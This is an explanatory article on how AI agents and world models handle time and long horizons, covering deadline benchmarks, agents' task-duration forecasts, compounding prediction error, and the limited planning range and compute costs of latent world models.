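An escape-room test requires the agent to act before an option disappears. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*, placed agents in simulated rooms containing an object such as a voice recorder. When the agent plays the recording, it hears how to find a password, which appears for 20 seconds and then vanishes for good. Walking, turning and grabbing use time at fixed rates, and a full turn takes six seconds. The score is the fraction of the time limit left when the agent finds the password, or zero if the agent doesn't find it in time.

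An agent built on GPT-4o averaged 68% over 11 rooms, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 56% and Gemini 3 Pro 47%. MGM-Omni-32B and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct scored zero. These differences are hard to attribute to an awareness of time. At the same level of difficulty but without a vanishing password, MGM-Omni-32B still escaped from none of the 11 rooms and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct from only three. An agent that always hurried would also do well without taking the deadline into account. In addition, only physical actions are listed as taking time, so a model can apparently think indefinitely before the password vanishes.

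### What a clock reading repairs

Giving the agent a clock solves only part of the problem. The clock supplies τ in the deadline formula, and a timetable or an instruction often supplies D, but none of these supplies R, the time the job will take.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested recent agents on 222 tasks, including programming, computer use and automated research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When asked how long a finished task had taken, the agents answered almost exactly if they had a tool that reported elapsed time, and nearly as accurately if their own logs had timestamps. Without any time cues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of the other two reached a factor of about 2.6.

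Agents that could check a clock did not always keep to a schedule. When asked to work for a set time, Astra typically missed it by a factor of 1.18 and Fable by a factor of 2.86. In one run, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and it answered after 15 minutes. Running each model in the other's harness changed the results much less than changing the model did.

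All three still forecast task times poorly. Each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while the median task took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. The typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. If Astra has 30 minutes left and forecasts 15 for a task, a typical error means the task could take 5 minutes or 44. Astra can stop on time, but it can't reliably tell beforehand whether it will have finished the work by then. Much of Sol's error comes from consistently overestimating by a factor of about three, which a planner could correct by dividing its forecasts by three. Fable and Astra overestimate by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 on average, so most of their error varies from task to task and no single correction would remove it.

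Part of the difficulty is that a model can receive the time of day but cannot observe its own speed, as Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. In that paper's experiments, GPT-5 typically overestimated how long short tasks would take by a factor of six. A harness could measure the model's speed and log how long similar tasks took. This seems an easy improvement, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave open whether knowing its speed would improve an agent's forecasts.

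A measured speed would not help with delays outside the agent, such as a supplier's delivery or, in some business simulations, revenue that arrives long after the spending that produced it. The agent has to estimate these delays from past records, and a single average may not be enough. If an order usually takes three days but sometimes takes six, a shop that relies on the usual time will sometimes run out of stock. Ordering three days earlier avoids this but ties up cash that the shop may need for something else.

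## Why predictions get worse the further ahead they reach

A shop that orders stock three days ahead needs to forecast what its shelves will hold when the stock arrives. Most world models forecast one step at a time, so a prediction for next month depends on every prediction in between. An error in one prediction carries over to later ones, and in some systems it grows.

### How one error leads to the next

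During ordinary training, a world model predicts each state from a recorded one, so a mistake in one prediction doesn't affect the next. In a rollout, each prediction after the first starts from the previous prediction, so errors carry forward. Suppose a shop has 40 boxes and its model predicts 31 for tomorrow, when the true number will be 30. The model then starts from 31 to predict the day after. Even if it gets that day's sales exactly right, its prediction will be one box too high, and any new mistake comes on top of that. With images, predicted frames may also differ slightly from anything in the training data, so the model tends to make larger mistakes on them than on real frames. Researchers call the combined effect compounding error.

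One way to measure how predictions worsen over time is to run a model twice over the same actions, once on its own predictions and once with the true state supplied at every step. *SkyJEPA* (2026) makes this comparison for a model of a four-rotor drone and also tracks how much error each step adds. Around the 30th step, the error in the drone's predicted position and orientation was growing by about 0.06 per step, compared with 0.14 for a rival model.

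Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on how large the error can become. It depends on two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error the model can make in a single step from a correct state. The second, L, is the sensitivity, the most by which one step can multiply the difference between two states. If two marbles start a centimetre apart and are at most 1.1 centimetres apart one step later, L is 1.1. At each step the old error grows by a factor of at most L, and the model adds at most ε:

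new error ≤ L × old error + ε

If the rollout starts from a correct state, the bound after k steps is

e(k) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply kε when L is exactly 1. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, prove it in this form for a world without randomness.

With ε = 0.01 and k = 50, the bound is about 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. At L = 0.9, each step shrinks the old error by a tenth, so the total levels off at 0.10 however long the rollout becomes. A hot drink behaves like this because it ends up at room temperature whatever its starting temperature. At L = 1.1, the bound grows exponentially. It passes 1 at step 26, so it is no longer useful after that for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1. A model with one-step predictions ten times as accurate can predict ten times as far at L = 1 before it reaches the same error, but only about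 24 steps further at L = 1.1.

The bound assumes a fixed sequence of actions, and ε must cover the worst prediction for any state and action, whereas researchers usually measure an average over recorded data. This difference matters because a planner searches for futures with high scores, and some futures score highly only because the model is wrong about them. However, L is the smaller of the model's and the world's sensitivities, so only one of them needs to damp errors. The bound also describes the worst case, in which every error pushes the same way. If L = 1 and the errors are independent and random, with a typical size of 0.01, they partly cancel, and their typical total after 50 steps is 0.07 instead of 0.5.

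### A count that is never corrected

A stock record has a sensitivity of exactly 1. If it is one box too high today, it will still be one box too high tomorrow, provided the day's deliveries and sales are recorded correctly. If the record has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and nobody corrects it, the probability that it is still right after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If each mistake is a single box, the record will be off by about one box on average, which hardly matters to a shop with 500 boxes. Small errors matter a great deal near a limit. A van with a tenth of a litre of fuel drives on for a while and a van with none stops, so a tiny difference in fuel soon becomes a large difference in position. L can be enormous at such a threshold, which makes the bound useless. Other limits remove errors. If the delivery robot stays at the charger until its battery is full, it leaves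 with ten units whatever its model predicted on the way there. It then has nine minutes of travel left and one unit to spare, so the plan fails if each minute uses over about 0.11 units more than predicted.

### Where errors fade and where they grow

The examples suggest that long-range error depends at least as much on the system being predicted as on the model, and experiments support this. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) varied the system, the data and the training method, using simulated and real-world data. They found that the system's dynamics influenced the size and shape of the long-range error most.

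Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, tested a kind of model that seems well suited to businesses. A graph world model represents the state as a network. Its nodes might be tools, tasks or agents, and its links show which of them depend on or communicate with each other. An error at one node can spread along the links, so the bound has to account for the network's shape. In Song and Cai's version, the sensitivity is roughly a measure of how densely connected the network is, multiplied by a measure of how strongly the trained model amplifies its inputs. For 50 nodes, the first measure ranges from 2 for a simple chain to 49 for a network in which every node links to every other.

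The estimated products ran from about 9 to 225, so the bound would allow errors to explode on every network. But five of the six models tested had a lower median error 48 steps ahead than one step ahead. A standard message-passing network, for example, went from 0.0018 to 0.0003. Only the plain graph convolutional network got worse, from 0.58 to 0.99. The fully linked network, which had the highest estimated sensitivity, had the lowest error at 32 steps. Errors mostly shrank because these simulated networks settle down, much as the hot drink does, and a settled state is easy to predict. When Song and Cai disturbed the state on purpose, the disturbance quickly died away. The paper's summary says that rollout error rises with the horizon, but in these figures it falls for most of the models.

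Prediction was harder when the links themselves changed, because the model then had to predict the links as well as the nodes, and a wrong link sends later information to the wrong place. At 32 steps, models trained on changing links had one-eleventh the error of the same models trained on fixed links, and they did better in all 36 comparisons. A company's network also changes, for instance when it loses a supplier, so a model trained only on a stable period may do badly when a plan depends on such a change.

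### Training on longer sequences

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the task it will have to perform, by letting it run for many steps and scoring the result instead of scoring only the next state. This also gives more weight to early steps, whose errors have longer to grow, whereas one-step training weights all steps equally. At L = 1.1, an error in the first of 50 steps has grown by a factor of about 107 by the end, while an error in the last step has not grown at all.

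Training a model on long predictions is hard mainly because of the computation involved. To improve a 100-step prediction, the program has to trace the error back through 100 uses of the model, which takes a lot of memory and often makes training unstable. Li and colleagues avoid this with a model that skips the steps in between. One network compresses the whole sequence of actions into a single list of numbers, and a second uses that list and the starting state to predict the final state in one pass. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) had already proposed predicting the state after several actions directly, for the same purpose.

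Li and colleagues tested their direct model on four simulated bodies, including a walking humanoid. The most informative comparison is with ADM, an earlier model that processes actions one after another and normally trains on only two or three steps. They also trained a version of ADM on sequences of up to 100 steps. The table gives the average squared error for the humanoid, with every quantity rescaled to a common range.

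| Steps ahead | ADM, trained on up to 3 steps | ADM, trained on up to 100 steps | Direct model, trained on up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement comes from the longer training, since ADM gets nearly all of it without skipping any steps. The table also shows that both models with long training are about twice as bad as the original ADM at predicting the next step, which is the one the agent is about to take. The direct model's range is also limited. For a running two-legged body, its unscaled error rose from 3.7 at 100 steps to 18.9 at 200, which is longer than any sequence it was trained on. A version trained on at most 50 steps failed soon after 50 steps.

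*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one-step models with a diffusion model that generates a whole sequence of states at once. Across nine tasks, policies trained on the one-step models became clearly worse as the simulated horizon grew from one step to five. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) also found that, in text, models that did not feed their predicted states back in were more accurate far ahead. A related approach still chains predictions but shortens the chain by using a high-level model in which each step covers many actions.

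Direct prediction is particularly weak when resources are limited, because a plan must stay within its limits at every step and a correct-looking final state doesn't show that it did. A model that jumps straight to minute 17 might place the delivery robot at the workshop without representing that its battery ran out at minute 10. The program can query the model for each intermediate state separately, as Li and colleagues did to draw a 70-step sequence of the game Pong. But nothing forces these separate predictions to be consistent, so the predicted charge could rise while the robot is driving. The team measured only predictions and left planning for future work.

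### Starting again from real states

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a real state the agent has visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The agent stores the states it visits. The program then picks stored states at random, runs the model for a few steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Sutton's Dyna did the same but ran the model for only one step.

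Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first bound on the policy's performance was best with rollouts of length zero, which means not using the model at all. The bound assumed that the model's errors rise steeply once the policy changes and visits new states. When the team measured this rise, it was much smaller than assumed, especially with more training data, and a revised bound justified short rollouts. With short rollouts, the method needed 300,000 real steps on a simulated four-legged body to reach a level that a leading method without a model reached after 3 million.

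In a one-legged hopping task, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. The model was still reasonably accurate over 200 steps, but rollouts of that length produced a worse policy, and at 500 steps they were too inaccurate for effective learning. These results come from one model and one task. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) varies rollout length with the model's estimated reliability. Using a model trained to limit compounding error, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that longer rollouts gave better robot policies throughout the range it tested. One possible reason is that the policy learns only from successes and failures, and longer rollouts reach a success more often.

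Short rollouts also have a drawback, because the agent must first have visited the right states. If the delivery robot predicted only seven minutes ahead from the start, it would never discover that the direct route leaves it stranded. It would discover this at once in a short rollout from the post room with three units left, but it could start there only if it had already made that mistake or someone had recorded it. It would then need a value function to carry that information back to the start.

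Model predictive control also returns to real states, because it makes a new rollout after every observation. If a quantity is hidden, someone has to measure it. If staff count the shop's boxes every ten steps, the record with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step is always at least 90% likely to be right. But a count made next month cannot improve an order placed today. An observation also helps little once no other options remain, as happens to the robot after its fourth minute on the direct route.

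### Why a more accurate model can plan worse

All these remedies aim to improve plans by improving predictions, but better predictions don't always lead to better plans. Planning depends on the differences between actions, which the average error hardly reflects. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and another takes 11. A model that predicts 15 and 16 minutes is off by five minutes on each route but still picks the faster one. A model that predicts 10.8 and 10.2 minutes is off by less than a minute on each but picks the slower one.

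Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, but it is then used to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, which the training doesn't take into account. The team collected 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running body. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data covering the full range of states had no clear relationship to reward.

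In another test, the team set out to spoil a good model of the cart without making it less accurate. Adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the test data improved slightly. A model can therefore pass any check based on average one-step error and still contain errors that lower the reward, though the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such errors. As a partial remedy, the team gave more weight to training data near the best path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance, and a model trained too close to that path failed when the agent strayed from it.

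Recent latent world models have the same problem. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) followed a JEPA model through further training. The first pass through the data reduced one-step error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints (saved versions of the model) in one environment, the error fell by another 15% but had almost no correlation with planning success. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) likewise found that models with similar one-step errors could differ greatly in the quality of their chosen plans.

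*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error shown in the route example. One is shared by all the candidate plans, like the five extra minutes, and the other distorts the differences between them. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences ranked the plans better than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate study in which the agent carried out the chosen actions, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. The shared error also matters when resources are limited. If the workshop closes in 12 minutes, predictions of 15 and 16 minutes would rule out both routes, although either would arrive in time.

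### Three versions of LeWorldModel

The clearest example comes from *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, August 2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small latent world model of the JEPA type. Singh tested three checkpoints: the original developers' release, an early one of Singh's own, and a later one with several data-processing errors corrected. In the task, TwoRoom, a dot must move through two rooms joined by a door. The goal was a position that a recorded run had reached either 25 or 100 steps after the start, and the planner had 50 steps to get there. The table gives results for 50 attempts at each distance. A model that assumed nothing moves would have a one-step error of 1.

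| Version | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away | Average final distance from the farther goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

For the nearer goal, success rises with accuracy. For the farther goal, the least accurate model, an early version, is by far the best. The other two reached the goal more often than random actions did, but they typically overshot and ended up farther from it on average. With 150 steps instead of 50, the early version's success rate rose to 80%, while the other two reached only 14% and 26%. Choosing the model with the lowest one-step error would therefore have meant choosing one that failed at most of the distant goals.

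Compounding error is an unlikely explanation, because the planner planned 25 steps ahead in both tests and only the distance to the goal changed. Singh suggests that an accurate model may make extreme actions look clearly best, so that the planner commits to them and goes too far, but did not test this. The difference may instead come from the number of input frames rather than accuracy, since the early version received one frame and the other two received three. The result comes from one task, one model family and a single training run per version. Such findings can be fragile. In the same paper, a 39-point difference between two kinds of goal disappeared with another checkpoint, even though the experiment was planned in advance.

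A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), examined what the model would need to reverse the corrected version's drop from 94% to 26%. It concluded that the problem was how the planner scored its rollouts, and that the model needed no changes. This fits a broader finding in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) that a world model can guide a planner only when the target is close to the end of the rollout.

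## How far ahead a planner can choose good actions

A planner that predicts five steps ahead can compare ways of reaching a cup five steps away. If the cup is fifty steps away, every prediction ends long before the robot gets there, so the planner has to judge each plan by its first five steps. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measured the plannable range, which is the greatest distance to a target at which a world model still reliably ranks good actions above random ones. The range was between five and ten steps, on robot tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps.

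### Searching by sampling

The planner in that study combines model predictive control with the cross-entropy method, which also chose the movements of V-JEPA 2-AC's robot arm. It first draws 100 random action sequences, each five steps long. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner scores the outcomes and keeps the best ten sequences. It then draws 100 new sequences from a bell curve with the same average and spread as those ten. After three rounds, the robot carries out the first step of the final average and observes the result. The next search starts from what remains of the old plan.

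If g is the list of features for the target image and zₖ is the list that the model predicts for step k of a rollout with K steps, the score is

score = the smallest value of 1 − cos(zₖ, g) for k = 1, …, K

The cosine distance, 1 − cos, is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens, so a lower score is better. Because the formula takes the smallest value, it scores a sequence by its closest approach to the target, even if the sequence moves away afterwards. The formula has no term for the resources a plan uses, so the delivery robot's remaining charge affects the score only if the features encode it.

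### A range of five to ten steps

The team worked mainly in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They stopped successful expert demonstrations partway and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. The target was the image the expert saw 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 steps later. A ranking counted as reliable if, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

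With V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder, 0.5% of random sequences beat the expert's sequence when the target was five steps away, 5% did at ten steps, and 33% did at twenty. Its range was therefore ten steps, though the true limit could be anywhere between ten and twenty because the team tested no distance in between. Of the four other encoders, one also had a range of ten steps and the other three had a range of five.

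More powerful components did not extend the range. A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but still had a range of ten steps. With ten times as many candidates, the planner still failed all 60 attempts at three tasks it had never solved. Training the predictor on its own predictions did help. Five-step rollouts doubled the range compared with training on single steps, but twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further.

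### Why perfect prediction is not enough

To rule out compounding error as the explanation, the team replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner still looked only five steps ahead. Its target moved along an expert's demonstration, always a fixed number of steps ahead of the robot, and the score was the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions. The planner succeeded in 92% of 320 episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps ahead.

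The learned model succeeded in 76% and 40% of episodes at the same two distances. Perfect prediction thus raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points for a near target and by almost nothing for a far one. The comparison is approximate because the two planners measured distance differently, but it makes it unlikely that prediction error was the main cause of the failure at twenty steps.

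A score based on distance goes wrong in two ways. For example, a traveller going from London to Edinburgh might score each possible five-minute walk by how far it leaves her from Edinburgh. All the walks would score nearly the same, because none gets her noticeably closer. If the railway station is to the south, the best walk might even score worst.

On one task, the best random candidate plan scored 40% better than the average one when the target was five steps away, but only 3% better when it was twenty steps away. At twenty steps, a small, irrelevant difference can determine which plan the planner chooses.

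The evidence on detours is more mixed. A robot may have to move its gripper away from a target position to get hold of an object. In the drawer-closing task, with the target twenty steps ahead, about 75% of random sequences scored better than the expert's, so the planner would have done better to ignore the score. But the distance to the target fell almost steadily along most expert demonstrations, which suggests that detours cause only part of the problem. Singh tested the effect of detours on 110 pairs of goals at matching distances, with one goal in the same room as the dot and the other behind the wall. One version of LeWorldModel reached 79% of the goals in the same room and 40% of those behind the wall. With a corrected action scale, the figures were 75% and 62%. The difference disappeared when Singh switched to a more accurate version of the model, which reached 15% and 21%, but success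 was so rare that these results could hide a moderate effect of detours.

If the score is at fault, a better score should help even when the world model stays the same. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, tested this with a model of the LeWorldModel type. They first checked whether ordinary distance could tell which of two moments in a recording, five actions apart, was closer to the goal. In a simple four-room world, with the goal about 100 actions away, it was right 50.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. They then trained a small network to measure distance differently. It receives a starting moment from a recording together with a nearer and a farther later moment, and training reduces the loss

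max(0, m + d(start, near) − d(start, far))

where d is the learned distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the farther moment is at least m more distant than the nearer one. The network therefore learns from the order of events and needs no rewards. It raised the accuracy of the comparison to 61.5%, and average success on four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. Part of this gain may have another cause, because on the task of moving a cube Yu and Ye also halved the planner's horizon.

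The cube task also gives the best evidence that a score can penalise necessary preparation. When the planner scored only the last predicted state, it succeeded in 63% of attempts. When it averaged the learned distance over every predicted state, success fell to 4%. According to Yu and Ye, the planner avoided the steps before a grasp because they look far from the goal.

A learned distance solves only part of the problem. In the Meta-World experiments, scoring networks trained on demonstrations did no better than cosine distance. Yu and Ye's distance is also defined to be the same in both directions, so it can't represent the fact that driving drains a battery and driving back doesn't recharge it. A correct value function could represent this and would not need a long rollout. The limit of five to ten steps therefore applies to planning by distance, but doesn't necessarily apply to every use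 of a world model.

### What brings a distant goal within reach

The team then let the planner control the simulated arm from start to finish on all 16 tasks. In most conditions, the planner received only an image of the completed task. The number of predictions per decision is the number of candidates times the rollout length times the number of rounds.

| Rollout length | New observation after each step | Target | Predictions per decision | Success |
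|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | No | Completed task | 1,500 | 23% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Completed task | 1,500 | 30% |
| 30 steps | No | Completed task | 9,000 | 36% |
| 30 steps | Yes | Completed task | 1,530 | 47% |
| 30 steps | Yes | Completed task | 9,000 | 52% |
| 5 steps | Yes | Subgoals 5 steps ahead | 1,500 | 76% |

Feedback alone helps little with a short rollout. A new observation corrects the planner's view of the present, but the planner still predicts only five steps ahead and compares the result with a picture of a distant goal. Feedback added 16 percentage points with 30-step rollouts, which could usually reach the goal, compared with seven points with five-step rollouts.

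Longer rollouts helped even when the planner considered fewer plans to keep the number of predictions about the same. With 17 candidates instead of 100, success still rose from 30% to 47%. In the ranking test, rollouts that reached the target restored the ability to tell the expert's actions from random ones out to at least twenty steps, the greatest distance tested, even though errors accumulate over such rollouts.

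Accuracy starts to matter again once the rollout is long enough. On eight tasks with a target twenty steps ahead, lengthening the rollout from five to twenty steps raised success from 4% to 55% with the perfect simulator and from 17% to 37% with the learned model. Some of the difference in gains probably comes from prediction errors, though here too the two planners used different scores.

Ranking the expert's actions above random ones is also an easy test. The team repeated it with slightly altered copies of the expert's actions. At a distance of twenty steps, with a rollout of the same length, about 12% of the copies scored better than the expert's sequence, whereas none of the random sequences had. Choosing between three and four minutes at the charger resembles this harder test, because the two plans are nearly identical and only one may meet the deadline.

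The largest gain came from subgoals five steps ahead, which kept every target within the rollout. The world model contributed a great deal to this result, since an untrained predictor with the same subgoals succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes in an earlier comparison on four of the tasks. But the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, with every object in the same place, so the 76% measures how well the model can follow a route that someone has already found.

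The study has other limits. The team trained only the predictor and kept the visual encoders frozen. All the control experiments used one simulator and one kind of arm, and the overall range comes from just four tasks with doors and drawers. The team also checked 2,958 recordings of a physical robot arm and found ranges of zero to five frames, at most one second of video, but no robot acted on the resulting plans. On data unlike its training data, the released V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions when the target was one frame ahead but was close to chance at ten frames.

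LeWorldModel, which trains its own encoder, has similar trouble with distant goals. In *WA-JEPA*, An, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave it only the final goal in three long tasks, and it succeeded in 2% to 7% of attempts on each. Frozen encoders are therefore unlikely to explain the whole problem, although An and colleagues did not vary rollout length to find the cause.

### Planning time as a scarce resource

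Planners use short rollouts, even if longer ones work better, because longer ones take more computation. At 1,500 predictions per decision, an episode of 100 decisions takes 150,000 predictions. With 30-step rollouts and the same number of candidates, it takes 900,000. Computing also takes time, during which deadlines approach and the world may change.

Planning time depends heavily on the type of model. Meta compared its V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video world model from Nvidia, on the same robot arm and the same kind of graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one movement, evaluating 80 candidates in each of ten rounds, or about 0.3 seconds per prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates in 16 seconds, or about 0.002 seconds per prediction. At these speeds, a pick-and-place job of 18 movements would take 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos and about five with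 V-JEPA 2-AC.

V-JEPA 2-AC also gave better results, mainly when the arm had to handle objects. In that comparison, the arm put the cup in the right place in eight of ten trials and the box in five, while with Cosmos it never managed either. Both models were good at moving the hand to a given position, with success rates of 100% for V-JEPA 2-AC and 80% for Cosmos. But even V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in only a quarter of its trials across the two laboratories, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

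These times are for planning one movement ahead. Planning ten movements ahead with the same number of candidates would raise V-JEPA 2-AC's time from 16 seconds to 160, and the planner might also need more candidates.

Smaller models have since made planning much faster. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reported completing a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than an earlier latent model, DINO-WM. The new model has only 15 million parameters and describes each image with about 200 times fewer pieces of data. The paper still describes its planning as limited to short horizons.

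*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) predicts all the steps of a candidate in parallel instead of one after another. This cut prediction time by about four fifths but total search time by only about half, because the planner also spends time on other work. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts only the final state of each candidate, in a single pass. The table combines that paper's measurements of three small models with Meta's figures.

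| World model | Time to compute one plan | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | RTX 4090 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 16 seconds | RTX 4090 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.73 seconds | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 0.39 seconds | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Fast-JEPA | 0.011 seconds | RTX PRO 6000 |

The first two models controlled a real arm in unfamiliar laboratories, while the other three solved small simulated tasks on a newer card. The fall from 16 seconds to about a hundredth of a second therefore does not measure progress on a single problem.

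The change in how the number of predictions grows with the horizon may matter more in the long run. With N candidates, I rounds and a horizon of H steps, an ordinary search needs about N × I × H predictions. Fast-JEPA needs about N × I + H, plus a few calls to a network that proposes an initial plan. For 100 candidates, three rounds and 30 steps, that is 330 predictions instead of 9,000, and shortening the horizon to five steps would save only 25 more. If each prediction takes about the same compute, there is no longer much reason to keep the horizon short. But the main results are for the benchmarks' standard goals, so they don't show how far ahead the method could plan.

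Search may add little on these tasks. Fast-JEPA succeeded in 96.5% of attempts on average, but GC-IDM, which learns to infer actions directly from the current state and the goal, reached 96.3%. An and colleagues also avoid search. Their network proposes one plan, predicts the result and corrects the plan three times, which made planning 11 to 33 times faster than with LeWorldModel. Given only a distant final goal, it reached 90% of the goals in the two-room world but 5% when it had to push a block into place.

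Most benchmarks pause while the planner computes. DynaGoal, a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, keeps running, so a worse plan that is ready sooner can succeed where a better one comes too late. In one part, the deadline covers both planning and acting, and Fast-JEPA succeeded in 88% of attempts. In another, goals move or a doorway shifts during planning, and Fast-JEPA succeeded in 74%.

### Whether realistic video helps an agent act

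Video world models use much of their computation to generate details that a planner may not need. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-looking predictions lead to better actions in closed-loop tasks, where the agent replans from real observations. A vision-language model usually proposes the plans, and a world model generates the predicted view for each.

The benefit of a world model depended on the task. In navigation to a place shown in a photograph, success rose from 35% without a world model to 47% with the best one. In recognizing partly hidden objects, it rose from 50% to 65%, but the generated views also helped identify the object, so not all of the gain came from better planning. With a robot arm, the best world model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or about four more successes in 200 episodes. A weaker arm controller gained much more,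 from 24% to 45%, perhaps because it left more mistakes to correct.

Visual quality, as scored by networks trained to match human preferences, was a poor guide to success in the recognition task. Some models with attractive videos helped the agent less than models with plainer ones. Success was more closely related to how well the generated view matched what the agent would really have seen after its action. Further training on recorded actions improved this match. With that training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 61%, compared with 58% for an untuned model with 14 billion.

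More computation during planning also helped. When the smaller model generated an average of 11 possible futures per episode instead of three, success rose from 53% to 61%. But these were short predictions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the video models performed poorly over long horizons because they had few ways to keep track of earlier events. Giving them a panoramic view instead of a forward one did not reliably help.

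## Reaching goals beyond the imagined future

A planner with a short rollout can still work towards a distant goal if it has some guide to what happens after the rollout ends. A value function can estimate later rewards, a slower world model can supply a nearer target, and a trained policy can propose actions that have worked in similar situations. Each leaves out most details of the distant future, possibly including limits on money or battery charge.

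### A short rollout plus an estimate of the rest

When a rollout covers H steps, the planner can add up the rewards it predicts along the way and then add the value of the state in which the rollout ends:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(s_H)

Here rₖ is the predicted reward at step k, s_H is the last predicted state and V is the value function. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite in a task with no fixed end. At γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its full amount (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). How much this matters depends on the step length. For a shop that plans day by day, 1,000 steps are almost three years, but for a game-playing agent that acts 20 times a second, they are 50 seconds.

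The delivery robot example shows what V adds. Suppose the robot earns one point for collecting the parcel and one for delivering it, the rollout ends at minute 12, and γ is 0.997 per minute. If the planner counts only the rewards inside the rollout, the direct route scores 0.98 and the route by way of the charger scores 0.97, so the planner chooses the direct route and strands the robot. A correct value function adds nothing to the direct route, which ends the rollout with three units of charge left. It adds 0.95 to the charger route, which ends with six units left and the delivery five minutes away. The charger route then scores 1.92, compared with 0.98 for the direct route.

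Heavier discounting reverses the result. At γ = 0.9 per minute, the direct route scores 0.53 and the charger route 0.50. The planner picks the direct route even though every prediction and value is correct, because discounting gives little weight to a delivery so far in the future.

A value function can account for a budget beyond the end of a rollout only if it takes the remaining charge as an input, discounts future rewards mildly enough, and is trained on data that includes robots with nearly empty batteries.

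### What value functions learn about resources

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) checked whether a trained value function takes such conditions into account. They used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool, and gains or loses 0.1 points for each unit of health it gains or loses. Food, water and energy run down over time, and the agent's health falls when one of them runs out. The agent had no separate world model and learned by trial and error over 10 billion steps. It received its inventory as symbols, so it did not have to read quantities from a picture.

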